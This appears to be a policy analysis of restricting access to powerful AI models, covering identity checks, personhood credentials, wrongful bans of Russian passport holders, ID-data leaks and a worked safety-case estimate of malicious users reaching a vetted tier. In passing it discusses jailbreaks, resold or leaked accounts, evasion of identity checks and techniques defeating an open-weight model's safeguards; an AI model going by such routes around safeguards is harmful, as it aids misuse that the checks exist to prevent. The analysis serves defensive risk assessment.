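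Sending alerts to the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's API key. A bank's security team, for example, can find out which system a stolen key came from much faster than Anthropic could. But if the customer is misusing the model, alerts work badly because they go to the people responsible. The virologists' platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans in May.

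Anthropic therefore has to be careful about whom it lets use the system. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says that zero retention is unavailable for models such as Fable 5.1 unless Anthropic has expressly authorised it for the organisation. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready, so it had no stored records of their traffic to search for patterns.

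### Proving one person without a name

A developer could make bans last without learning anybody's name by requiring users to have a personhood credential. This is a digital token that proves its holder is a real person and that the issuer has given them only one. The issuer, such as a government office, checks the person once and signs the credential, which then stays on their phone. When they open an account, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

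The phone also calculates a pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the name of the service. A person always gets the same pseudonym at OpenAI, for example, and a different one at Anthropic that nobody can connect to the first. If OpenAI bans the pseudonym, the person cannot come back with a new one. If OpenAI allows the person several accounts, they all have the same pseudonym, so OpenAI can read the requests from all of them together.

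The issuer has to handle lost phones carefully. If a replacement credential came with a new secret, a banned user could report the phone lost and start again.

The credential can't be used to trace a user, because the developer sees only a pseudonym and the issuer, who knows the user's name, can't tell which pseudonym is theirs. If police were investigating a request for help with a pathogen, the developer could give them the conversation and the pseudonym, but they would need something else, such as a payment card or network address, that might lead to the user. Developers also couldn't warn each other about a banned person, because that person would have a different pseudonym with each developer. Some designs restore tracing by letting a court or another trusted body reveal the user's name, but users must then trust that body.

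People can also sell their credentials. Worldcoin scans have sold on the black market for under $30 each, and at that price replacing 100 banned accounts would cost less than $3,000. Personhood credentials seem better suited to stopping mass abuse of ordinary models than to guarding the most dangerous models, whose developers may need to know whom to report.

### Where deterrence stops

The Frontier Model Forum says that linking a model's use to a verified identity creates accountability and "may deter" people from seeking help with biological weapons, but it cites no measurement of this effect. A cautious professional with a career to lose would probably hesitate, but many of the people developers worry about most are not in that position.

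Some attackers expect to be caught. Someone who plans to die in an attack, or to claim responsibility for it, has little reason to fear that usage logs will identify them.

Anthropic has banned some groups that a US court is unlikely ever to try. One, in northern Yemen, had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Another was a Russian espionage operation that had targeted Ukrainian officials. Reporting spies to the government they work for would achieve nothing, but sharing the information with their targets may help the targets defend themselves.

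Tracing can also lead to the wrong party. The thieves who used a stolen API key for three weeks were attacking other organisations through their victim's account, so an investigator who looked up the account holder would have found the company whose key was stolen.

Investigations also seem to be rare compared with bans. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail for a thorough assessment. In six months of that period, it banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons. A criminal who knew this might reasonably expect to lose an account but face no further consequences.

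Finally, the harm may be done before anyone reviews the activity. Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who reads the alert the next morning can warn the victim and close the account, but only an automatic block could have stopped the attack in progress. The group in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that ran without Claude by the time it lost its accounts.

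## Who loses access and what verification costs

Identity checks, vetting and bans also shut out people who mean no harm. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many applicants they refuse, so outsiders cannot count these people directly. Surveys, the companies' requirements and users' complaints give a rough idea of who they are.

### People without an accepted document

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The figure was just over a billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births nobody registered. Anthropic already bars anyone under 18 from using Claude, so an identity check could shut out perhaps 400 million adults at most.

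Identity documents are scarcest in sub-Saharan Africa, where about 80% of adults have one and the rate is below 70% in nine countries. In some countries, women are less likely than men to have one, and in Niger the gap is 20 percentage points. For many people without a document, an AI company's identity check is a minor obstacle compared with others they face. In developing countries, about 41% of adults without one say they cannot buy a SIM card.

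The survey does not count people who have official documents that the companies do not accept. Anthropic accepts identity documents from "most countries", according to the Claude Help Center, which does not list the exceptions. Anthropic does not accept temporary paper documents, so a driver waiting for a replacement licence or an asylum seeker with a paper permit could fail verification.

Software will also reject some people whose documents are fine. A service that only just met the limits in NIST's guideline would reject 10% of genuine documents and 1% of matching faces. About 11% of honest applicants would then fail on the first try, assuming the two errors are unrelated. Retaking a blurred photograph will help some of them, but applicants with a scratched card may fail every time.

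Some applicants who fail verification cannot try again. A developer posting as ryanlldridge on OpenAI's forum had submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical card. OpenAI rejected it, and the account page then listed verification as unavailable to the organisation. Someone replied that one rejection can make an organisation ineligible to try again. Fraudsters also submit screen captures, so OpenAI had good reason to reject the image, but a permanent bar is a heavy penalty for misreading the instructions.

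### People without an institution

When OpenAI introduced organisation checks in 2025, it warned that some organisations might not qualify, Biometric Update reported. A company with a finance department can easily give OpenAI its registered name and tax number, but a small group of volunteers who maintain open-source software may have neither.

Independent researchers can apply only for the lower tier of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. OpenAI's biology programme takes only organisations, so a doctoral student can ask a university to apply, but a biologist between jobs has no organisation to apply through.

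Individual applicants need an eligible subscription, hardware security keys and an identity check. OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member of the programme since April 2026 could not add the required security to a work account. Support staff suggested opening a personal account. The member did so and passed the identity check, but was then told that the account was unverified or ineligible.

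Another user, Mike, complained in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that OpenAI had refused him even though Persona had verified his documents in August 2025. OpenAI may have had reasons it did not share. People whose applications go smoothly rarely write such posts, so the posts are good evidence of how the process can fail but not evidence of how often it does.

Excluding open-source maintainers is particularly awkward because so much other software depends on their work. In 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in xz Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. An unpaid volunteer had maintained the tool for years, and a model that is good at finding flaws could be very useful to such a volunteer. But the back door came from someone who had contributed to the project for more than two years, apparently under a false name, until the volunteer shared control of the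 project. An AI developer therefore can't safely treat a long record of contributions as proof of good intentions.

Large organisations also got the strongest security models first, as when Anthropic chose the launch partners for Mythos Preview. A small security firm that has to wait for access can lose clients to those organisations even if its tools work as well as before.

The developers have responded to this complaint with usage credits, programmes that take applications, and free scans of open-source projects. Credits help only those who already have access. The free scans probably help a lone maintainer more, since the maintainer gets a list of flaws without having to qualify for the model.

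### Russian passport holders

In October 2026, Claude users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity with Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. He used Claude for work and had paid for his subscription two days before he uploaded his passport. He lost the account immediately and received no explanation.

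Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans. One published a letter, apparently from Anthropic, which said that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The letter did not name a violation. Another user appealed without success and could only export his old conversations.

Anthropic's published rules exclude people in Russia and employees of Russian companies, wherever they work, but do not mention citizenship. The company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted the next day that nobody had independently verified that nationality alone caused the bans or that the letter was authentic.

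The timing suggests that the passport mattered, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic may ban an account created in an unsupported location, so someone who opened one in Moscow and later moved to Auckland could lose it. Some of the users may work remotely for Russian employers. Anthropic had also been blocking people who reached Claude from Russia through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

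In June, a spokesperson for Anthropic said the checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The people asked for documents are therefore not a random sample either. The aim was to let these users appeal instead of suspending them outright. If the Russians were in this group, Anthropic suspected them of something before it saw a passport. This would also explain how staff could have reviewed the signals even though the ban came within moments of the upload.

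Meduza mentions that the banned users abroad lacked residence permits. Anthropic may therefore be treating a passport as evidence of where someone lives unless another document contradicts it, which would be consistent with its accepting some Chinese passports. This would most affect recent migrants, who have a visa and a lease but not yet a local identity card. A Russian who has lived in Auckland long enough to get a New Zealand driving licence could submit that instead, and it probably wouldn't show nationality.

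### Documents, faces and leaks

People who pass the check still have to hand over sensitive data. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since July 2026, covers an image of the identity document, the details on it, a photograph or video of the user, and "facial geometry templates", which are sets of measurements that software uses to compare faces.

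According to CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users*, Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps this data, but Anthropic's privacy policy gives no retention period for documents, selfies or templates. Under Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), Persona destroys face-scan data when the check is finished or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, depending on the customer's instructions, unless the law requires longer. The customer also decides how long Persona keeps other data. By default, Persona deletes everything from an age check as soon as it has a result, but the policy sets no such default for identity checks.

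Persona may also look people up in sources such as credit bureaus, government registers and social media. Users authorise their mobile carrier to give Persona information about their account and phone for fraud prevention. This authorisation lasts for as long as they remain customers of the company that requested the check.

Some people who could pass verification refuse it. In *We need to talk about org verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer would not send a photograph and planned to use another company's models. Another, in Germany, had paid a year in advance for a service built on OpenAI's models and found that the newer ones were unavailable without verification. The person who started the thread concluded that Persona keeps identity documents indefinitely. Persona's current policy does not establish that, but users cannot learn from it whether the documents are kept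 for a week or five years.

In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 Persona files on the open internet. The files were code from the part of Persona's software that runs on users' devices, and nobody reported finding users' documents among them. Gioino (2026) reports in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that the files showed 269 possible checks, including searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive said that the files were already public in compressed form and that customers choose which checks to run.

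A more serious leak happened at Discord, a chat platform, in September 2025, when an intruder seeking a ransom got into a supplier's customer-support system. Discord reported in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that about 70,000 users may have had photographs of their identity documents exposed. The group that claimed responsibility said it had stolen more than 2.1 million such photographs, but Discord disputed the attackers' figures.

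Discord blamed the breach on a contractor called 5CA. Proton, a company that sells privacy software, reports that 5CA denied being hacked or handling identity documents for Discord. *Discord confirms 70000 government IDs exposed in third party breach* (2025) says that the intruders compromised support systems managed by another supplier, Zendesk. A user whose passport was exposed could hardly have known which company held it.

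The photographs were there because users had appealed decisions about their age. Appeals are one of the main protections for people a check wrongly rejects, but they can create a second store of documents that more employees can open. Anthropic says it does not copy the images when reviewing appeals, which should reduce this risk.

Shorter retention would limit the size of any leak. If a developer checked a million people a year and kept their documents for three years, a thief could take three million sets of documents. With a 30-day limit, there would be about 82,000. The developer would still need to recognise banned users who return, but it could keep face templates for only those users.

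### What customer checks did to banking

A legal duty to know customers can lead a company to drop those who are expensive to check. In banking this is called de-risking, and it means closing the accounts of a whole class of customers instead of judging each one.

In 2013, Barclays told about 250 money-transfer businesses that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which carried money from Somalis abroad to relatives in a country with almost no working banks. Barclays only had to decide that Dahabshiil's business was worth less to it than the cost of monitoring it and the risk of a large fine, not that Dahabshiil was laundering money. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking found that profitability was the main factor in such decisions, and that the customers most affected included small foreign banks and charities working in dangerous countries.

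The arithmetic is similar for AI developers, although they do not face fines on that scale for admitting the wrong user. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. If a reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends two hours on a confusing application, the review uses up half of that revenue. A developer will readily pay the same $120 to review a corporate customer that spends $1 million a year.

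The benefits of banks' checks are hard to measure, and the best-known estimates are discouraging. In 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that European countries ultimately confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, calculated in 2020 that the rules recovered about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal money each year and cost businesses about $300 billion, or $100 for each dollar recovered.

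These figures depend on guesses about how much money criminals make. They count only money that authorities recover, so they omit schemes that traffickers abandon because no bank will take the cash, as well as convictions that relied on bank records. Levi, Reuter and Halliday argued in 2018 that nobody had good enough data to evaluate the system. The low recovery rates therefore do not prove that the checks are useless, but after decades of expensive regulation, supporters cannot show how much crime the checks prevent.

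### Whether tiers widen access

Developers can reply that many of the people shut out of a restricted model would not have had access to it anyway. If a model is too dangerous to give to everyone without safeguards, a developer that cannot tell users apart has to either give everyone a heavily guarded version or not release the model at all.

Anthropic admitted that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one such version, would block many more harmless requests than those in any earlier launch. It knew this would frustrate people, but accepted that to make the model's other abilities widely available.

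The value of a vetted tier depends on what the developer would have done without one:

| Person | One guarded version | Guarded version plus vetted tier | One permissive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who passes vetting | Often blocked | Served | Served |
| Honest researcher who fails vetting | Often blocked | Often blocked | Served |
| Attacker who fails vetting | Often blocked | Often blocked | Served |

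The vetted tier helps the first researcher and leaves the second no worse off than a single guarded version would. The second researcher loses only compared with a permissive version for everyone, which would also help the attacker. Such a version was probably never a realistic option for the most capable cybersecurity and biology models, so the developers' reply is strong.

This argument is weaker when researchers compete. Once rival firms have Mythos, someone who earns a living from bug bounties will less often be the first to find a flaw, even though the public model is as good as before. A vetted tier could also reduce the pressure on a developer to improve the public version, because the customers most able to complain no longer use it. This does not seem to have happened at Anthropic, which has loosened Fable's filters since June.

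The reply does not apply to people who lose the ordinary product. Under the ban, the Russian in New Zealand lost access even to the public version of Claude, with all its safeguards. By contrast, members of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme who do not meet its security rules return to standard access.

### Ways to reduce the losses

Falling back to standard access would be a sensible default when a developer doubts a user's documents but has no evidence of misuse. It would not suit regional rules, which forbid standard access too. There, the developer could give the user a few weeks to prove residence before closing the account, and refund the unused part of the subscription.

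Accepting other kinds of proof would help people who lack the usual document. A visa with a lease or a local bank account could show where a migrant lives. NIST's guideline already allows trained staff to help applicants without standard evidence, and people who know an applicant to vouch for them. Accepting digital identity cards would help fewer people than expected. In the countries with such schemes that the World Bank surveyed, only about 32% of adults own one, ranging from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey, and many owners presumably have a physical card too.

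Sponsors could vouch for people who have no employer. A software foundation might sponsor maintainers it has worked with, and a university might sponsor a former student. The xz case suggests that a sponsor should confirm who the person is as well as what they have contributed. Limiting how many people each sponsor may vouch for would make selling sponsorships less attractive. A sponsor whose candidates misused the model could lose the right to propose more.

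In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter recommends matching the checks to a tool's risk and using "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" to decide who is legitimate. Published criteria would let applicants find out whether they have any chance before handing over a passport. They would also help impostors prepare, so a developer might publish the kinds of evidence it accepts but keep secret the signs of fraud it looks for.

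A deadline for decisions would matter most to people who depend on the model for work. The developer could give a general reason for each refusal, such as an unreadable document, unproven residence or an ineligible organisation, without revealing which detail looked false. Someone not involved in the first decision should hear any appeal, and the developer should delete documents submitted for it soon afterwards.

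Developers could also publish how many people they refuse, how long decisions take, and how often appeals succeed. Anthropic already publishes the number of bans it overturns, so it could publish the same figure for identity checks, broken down by type of document and issuing country. The figures would show whether Russian passport holders living abroad lose their accounts more often than other people Anthropic asks to verify their identity. They might also help a fraudster choose which passport to forge, but broad categories would reveal little.

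## How much a user restriction can support in a safety case

Shutting out honest people is easier to justify if the restriction also keeps out most malicious ones. A developer that relies on a user restriction to argue that its model is safe should therefore estimate how many malicious people still get in and how much harm they could do. It can present that estimate and the supporting evidence in a safety case.

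### The claim and its evidence

The main claim might be that, for the next four months, giving 5,000 vetted users this model with reduced cybersecurity safeguards will not raise the expected harm from cyberattacks above a stated level. The claim specifies the users, the capability and a time limit because the argument may fail if any of them changes.

The main claim has five sub-claims, one for each assumption behind a user restriction. Each should allow for a stated share of failures, since no programme gets every case right.

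| Sub-claim | Evidence to accept | Too weak on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The identity is real | Results of fake applications to this programme | The number of fakes caught so far |
| The identified person operates the account | Surprise checks on randomly chosen accounts | A rule requiring security keys |
| That person has acceptable aims | Results of test applications with false employers or projects | The applicant's own statement, or a clean criminal record |
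| Those aims stay acceptable | How quickly staff notice planted misuse or a lost job | The date of the last review |
| Access and outputs stay with that person | Attempts to buy access, and audits of customers' products | A contract that forbids sharing |

Evidence should count only if a weak programme would probably have produced a different result. "We know of no misuse" fails this test, because a developer with poor monitoring would also know of none.

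Two of the sub-claims, that vetting stops malicious applicants and that outputs stay with approved users, can't be fully tested. Testers can check whether vetting catches lies about an employer or a project, but they can't fake bad intentions. If an honest tester applies under her own name with her real job, the vetting should approve her, and her approval doesn't show whether it would have stopped a malicious person with the same record. Outputs are even harder to follow, since no audit will reliably find attack code that a user emailed to a friend. The safety case should state both gaps and rely on other measures to cover them, such as limits on what the model will write.

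Small failure rates also add up. If each sub-claim is false for 2% of accounts, at least one sub-claim is false for between 2% and 10% of accounts, depending on how much the failures overlap.

### Estimating how many malicious users have access

A simple model counts malicious users who pass vetting and malicious outsiders who get access from someone else:

malicious users with access = (admitted users × share malicious × share missed by vetting) + (outsiders with leaked access × share malicious)

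(Strictly, the first "share malicious" is the share among applicants. Using the number of admitted users is close enough if the programme admits nearly all honest applicants.)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer admits 5,000 users, one in 10,000 applicants is malicious, and vetting misses half of the malicious ones. The expected number of malicious users admitted is then 0.25. If 1% of the accounts leak to one outsider each, 50 outsiders have access. The expected number of malicious outsiders with access is 0.5 if 1% of outsiders are malicious, and 10 if 20% are.

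| Who can use the model | Passed vetting | Got leaked access | Total malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 vetted users; 1% of outsiders malicious | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 vetted users; 20% of outsiders malicious | 0.25 | 10 | 10.25 |
| 10 million users, open to all | No vetting | No need | 1,000 |

The restriction cuts the number of malicious users by a factor of about 1,300 in the first row and about 100 in the second. Most of the reduction comes from admitting few people. Even with no vetting, 5,000 people drawn at random from the 10 million would include only 0.5 malicious users on average.

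In the second row, perfect vetting would lower the total only from 10.25 to 10, while halving the leaks would lower it to 5.25. The developer should therefore spend any additional money on preventing leaks. But this depends on how many malicious people apply. If one applicant in 100 were malicious, 25 malicious applicants would pass vetting, and better vetting would matter more than preventing leaks.

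A single leaked account could also let in far more outsiders than the average of one. If a member sold access through a relay service with 1,000 customers, that account would let in 20 times as many outsiders as the 50 leaks in the example.

Even the lowest total, 0.75 malicious users, is too high for a user restriction alone to make a very dangerous model safe. The threshold in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people. To meet it with 0.75 malicious users, the developer would have to show that each had less than about a one-in-7.5-million chance per year of causing such an event. The developer cannot show that by vetting users, so the rest of the argument has to come from safeguards on the model or from practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining a pathogen.

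### Why leaked access attracts malicious users

The developer should not assume that people with leaked access resemble the general public. Most people have little reason to look for it, because the public version does what they need or they can apply openly. Someone who expects to fail vetting, or who wants help that the public version refuses, has a much stronger reason to search, pay and risk being cheated.

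If one person in 10,000 is malicious and malicious people are 100 times as likely as others to obtain leaked access, they make up about 1% of those who have it. If they are 2,500 times as likely, they make up 20%. Nobody has measured this ratio for a restricted AI model.

The more harmless people seek leaked access to a model, the smaller the share of seekers who are malicious. Many harmless programmers use Chinese relays, for example, and the group that reportedly got into Mythos Preview seems to have been mainly curious. Such people have less reason to seek a highly permissive cybersecurity model when a good public version exists, so the malicious share is probably larger for that kind of model.

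A higher share of malicious people among the outsiders using leaked accounts does not always mean more danger. If 40 harmless outsiders stop using the accounts and ten malicious ones continue, the malicious share rises from 20% to 100%, but the number of malicious outsiders is still ten. The developer should therefore try to estimate that number directly.

### One answer or months of use

The developer has to count different people depending on whether an attacker needs only one answer from the model or months of its help.

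Suppose the developer finds and closes each leaked account after a month, and a new leak to a different outsider replaces it. At any moment 50 outsiders have access, but over a year 600 do. If 20% are malicious and one answer is enough, 120 people could have got what they wanted. If causing harm takes three months of continuous help, none of them could have finished unless they found another account.

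Monitoring has a similar effect. If each harmful request carries an independent 5% chance of a permanent ban, on average about 0.06 of the 10.25 malicious users in the table would finish an attack that takes 100 requests, compared with 9.7 for an attack that takes one.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their example safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm. They assume that a misuse attempt takes more than two weeks, and that the developer can fix a failing safeguard or restrict access within a month. In their illustrative simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a trick that defeats all the safeguards becomes public, so responding within a month is fast enough. A month would be far too slow to stop an attacker who needs one piece of working code.

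### How published safety work treats user access

In Clymer and colleagues' example of a public AI assistant, identity checks mainly make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. The developer measures this benefit in time. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many each tester gets answered and how many hours that takes. Testers keep their accounts even when the system would have banned them, but each time the developer adds to their recorded time the hours a banned user would need to get back in. A separate team estimates this delay by trying to evade the identity checks.

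The next step is to convert time into risk, using this calculation in simplified form:

expected harm = number of attempts × average chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success depends on how long people persist. Suppose a project takes 60 days with an unguarded model, and refusals and bans add 40. An attacker now needs 100 days to reach the same chance of success, so anyone who would have given up between day 60 and day 100 no longer reaches it. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm it would expect if its model did not exist.

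This method lets a developer compare an identity check with a filter, because it measures both in days of delay. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The method also fits a trusted-access programme poorly, because an approved user faces almost no delay on the requests the programme permits. Clymer and colleagues mention giving verified university virologists access to dangerous capabilities, but do not include such a group in their worked example. The attackers in that example are novices with less than $30,000, whereas a permissive cybersecurity model would also attract professionals and organised gangs.

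Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its version effective in July, covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Its planned protections include classifiers and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards", but the list includes no acceptable error rate for choosing those users.

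For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends that every developer extend the argument to its own staff. Staff access matters because a company's internal tools may have fewer safeguards than its products. Even a malicious employee with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Meeting that standard would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic presents it as a goal for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it alone.

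In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum classed user verification for biological risks as experimental or proposed, while every member company's safety framework already included refusal training and automated monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built large verification programmes.

### When one person defeats both vetting and safeguards

The failure rates of vetting and the model's safeguards can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. In that case, if 1% of malicious people can pass vetting and 1% can beat the safeguards, one in 10,000 can do both. But if one malicious person in 100 is an expert who can do both, and the other 99 can do neither, the two protections fail together 1% of the time, which is 100 times as often. Testing each protection separately would show a 1% failure rate in either case.

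The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining safeguards that fail independently, but vetting probably doesn't fail independently of the other safeguards. A skilled security professional can both write a convincing application and make an attack look like a routine test, as the three ransomware attackers from the incident-response industry might have done. A reviewer may also be less inclined to question a suspicious request after seeing that it came from an approved security firm.

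Trusted-access programmes strengthen this connection on purpose, because they remove some of the safeguards for users who pass the vetting. Someone who fooled the vetting would therefore also get past much of the second protection.

This means vetting compares less favourably with open access. If the public version's safeguards stop 99% of its 1,000 malicious users, ten get through, about as many as the 10.25 with access to the less restricted version in the worse case above. A developer that offers both versions has to add the two groups.

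Clymer and colleagues propose using separate teams, but this could miss people who are good at both tasks. For example, the identity team might take ten days on average to replace a banned account, while its fastest member takes one day. Adding ten days to every tester's time would then overstate the protection against an attacker with both skills. The developer could instead add the shortest time, or have one team try the whole process from application to harmful answer.

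Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A stolen Mythos login could score highly on the first three without any jailbreak, so developers could use the scale to rate leaked accounts too.

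### The time limit set by open-weight models

Restricting who may use one model prevents little harm once attackers can download another that is just as capable. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where its developer cannot ban them or read their requests.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated how far behind open-weight models are in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. They caution that some models' scores rest on only a few tests.

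The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar delay in its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The delay was longer for the network attacks, but AISI had fewer of those tests and considers them weaker evidence.

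AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted, came out in June, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, so for these tasks the restriction kept the capability scarce for about five months.

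Defenders can use such a period to fix flaws before attackers find them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. It also reports that similarly capable models had arrived by September. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores also put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview.

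A head start in finding flaws helps ordinary users only once they have the repaired software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks. Two weeks is very little time to find serious flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes.

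Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be kept from malicious people. This is a good argument against restricting an old model indefinitely, but a weaker one against restricting a new model. The best closed models scored 171 in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3, and a restriction can still limit who benefits from that gap. The safety case should count only the harm that attackers could not cause with the best open-weight model.

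A safety case that relies on a user restriction should have an expiry date. In cybersecurity, four months would be a cautious choice because it is the low end of AISI's range, with an earlier review if a strong open-weight model appears. Neither AISI's figure nor Epoch AI's applies to biology, where the delay before open-weight models catch up could be quite different.

### Measurements that would test the argument

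Developers could replace many of the invented numbers with measured ones. Red-team applications would help estimate the share of dishonest applicants whom vetting misses. Testers would apply with false employers, invented projects or borrowed identities, without reviewers knowing which applications were tests. If the developer refused all 300 test applications, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar ones would succeed. If six got through, the estimate would be 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.7% to 4.3%.

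The testers must want to succeed. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying testers for getting past safeguards, giving them at least the resources attackers would have, and making sure they own no shares in the developer. Experts would still have to use their judgement to assess illegal methods, such as using a stolen passport.

To estimate the leak rate, the developer could choose accounts at random and ask each holder, without warning, to appear on video and explain a recent piece of work. If five of 500 could not, the rate of suspicious accounts would be 1%, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 2.3%. Some of the five might be honest people who were on holiday, so staff would need to follow up. The check would miss an account holder who shares a login but can still answer the questions.

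Test purchases would show whether outsiders can buy access, at what price and how quickly. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on black markets, and developers could buy accounts the same way. The buyer should confirm that the seller is supplying the restricted model, since resellers sometimes substitute another. Each purchase could lead the developer to the account that leaked, though it also pays the seller.

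The developer could then compare the results of test purchases and monitoring to estimate how many leaks both have missed. Suppose test purchases uncover 20 leaked accounts, monitoring uncovers 25, and five appear on both lists. Monitoring found a quarter of the purchased accounts, so if it finds the same share of all leaks, there are about 100 in total, and both methods missed about 60. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if many leaks, such as logins shared quietly between friends, are invisible to both methods.

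Audits of redeployment would check whether business customers are passing the model on to other people. An auditor could compare the employees who have access with those the developer approved, list every product connected to the model, and try to reach the restricted version through the customer's public website. The auditor should check some randomly chosen customers as well as suspicious ones, because results from suspicious customers alone would not show how common redeployment is.
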